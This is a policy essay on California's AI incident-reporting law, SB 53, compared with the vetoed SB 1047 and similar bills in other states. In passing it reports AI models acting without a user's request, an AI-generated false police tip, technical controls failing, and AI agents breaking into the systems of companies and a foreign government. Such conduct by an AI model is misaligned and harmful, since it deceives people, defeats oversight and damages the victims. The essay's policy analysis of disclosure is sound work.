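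Incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily have had more influence. On 18 September Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and says it revived parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The federal task force's call for immediate disclosure also followed Anthropic's account of its models' behaviour.

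This supports part of the argument for reporting. Within about two months, information about real failures changed what politicians were willing to do, after years of warnings about hypothetical failures had not. But the information did not come through the system California had built to provide it. A confidential report to an emergency office might have had much less effect than the publicity.

Other new laws are weaker evidence. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California enacted two laws on independent checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, after legislators passed a large group of bills in August. SB 813 dates from 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can at most have helped it pass.

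Neely instead takes the Epoch case to show that private organisations can build the safety record and lawmakers can copy what works. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to judge which ships were safe, and in 1894 they funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Governments wrote rules later. Trajectory Labs had a strong reason to be honest because it knew that Epoch would publish too. Companies often lack that incentive. Anthropic was the only party that could have recognised the false police tip as the work of an AI model, and Google told the public about Gemini only when a newspaper asked.

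### The danger of a narrow law

Critics of SB 53 argue that a weak reporting law may be worse than a slow start, because it produces little evidence while suggesting that the state has dealt with the problem. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law, which lost safety and liability provisions. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

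SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its list of such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face attack fits those descriptions, though OpenAI could still have argued that it didn't increase the risk of critical harm. The broader law would therefore have made a report to the state more likely.

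The critics' strongest evidence is that California's definition spread to other states. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some incidents in which nobody had been hurt. New York then narrowed the act to match California's, and Illinois adopted essentially the same definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Legislators have reason to copy a law that has already escaped a veto and withstood an industry campaign, but they may copy its gaps before anyone has found them.

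It is less clear that SB 53 made further action seem unnecessary. The law's failure to cover the attack became an argument for stronger rules, and even OpenAI asked for an amendment. But this happened because OpenAI had made the attack public. Otherwise, the state would have had no report and no reason to think anything was missing.

California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027. Under the current definition, the office could truthfully record no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and a foreign government. Legislators who want to use the summary as evidence will need the office to state how narrow the definition is and list the publicly known cases that fell outside it.
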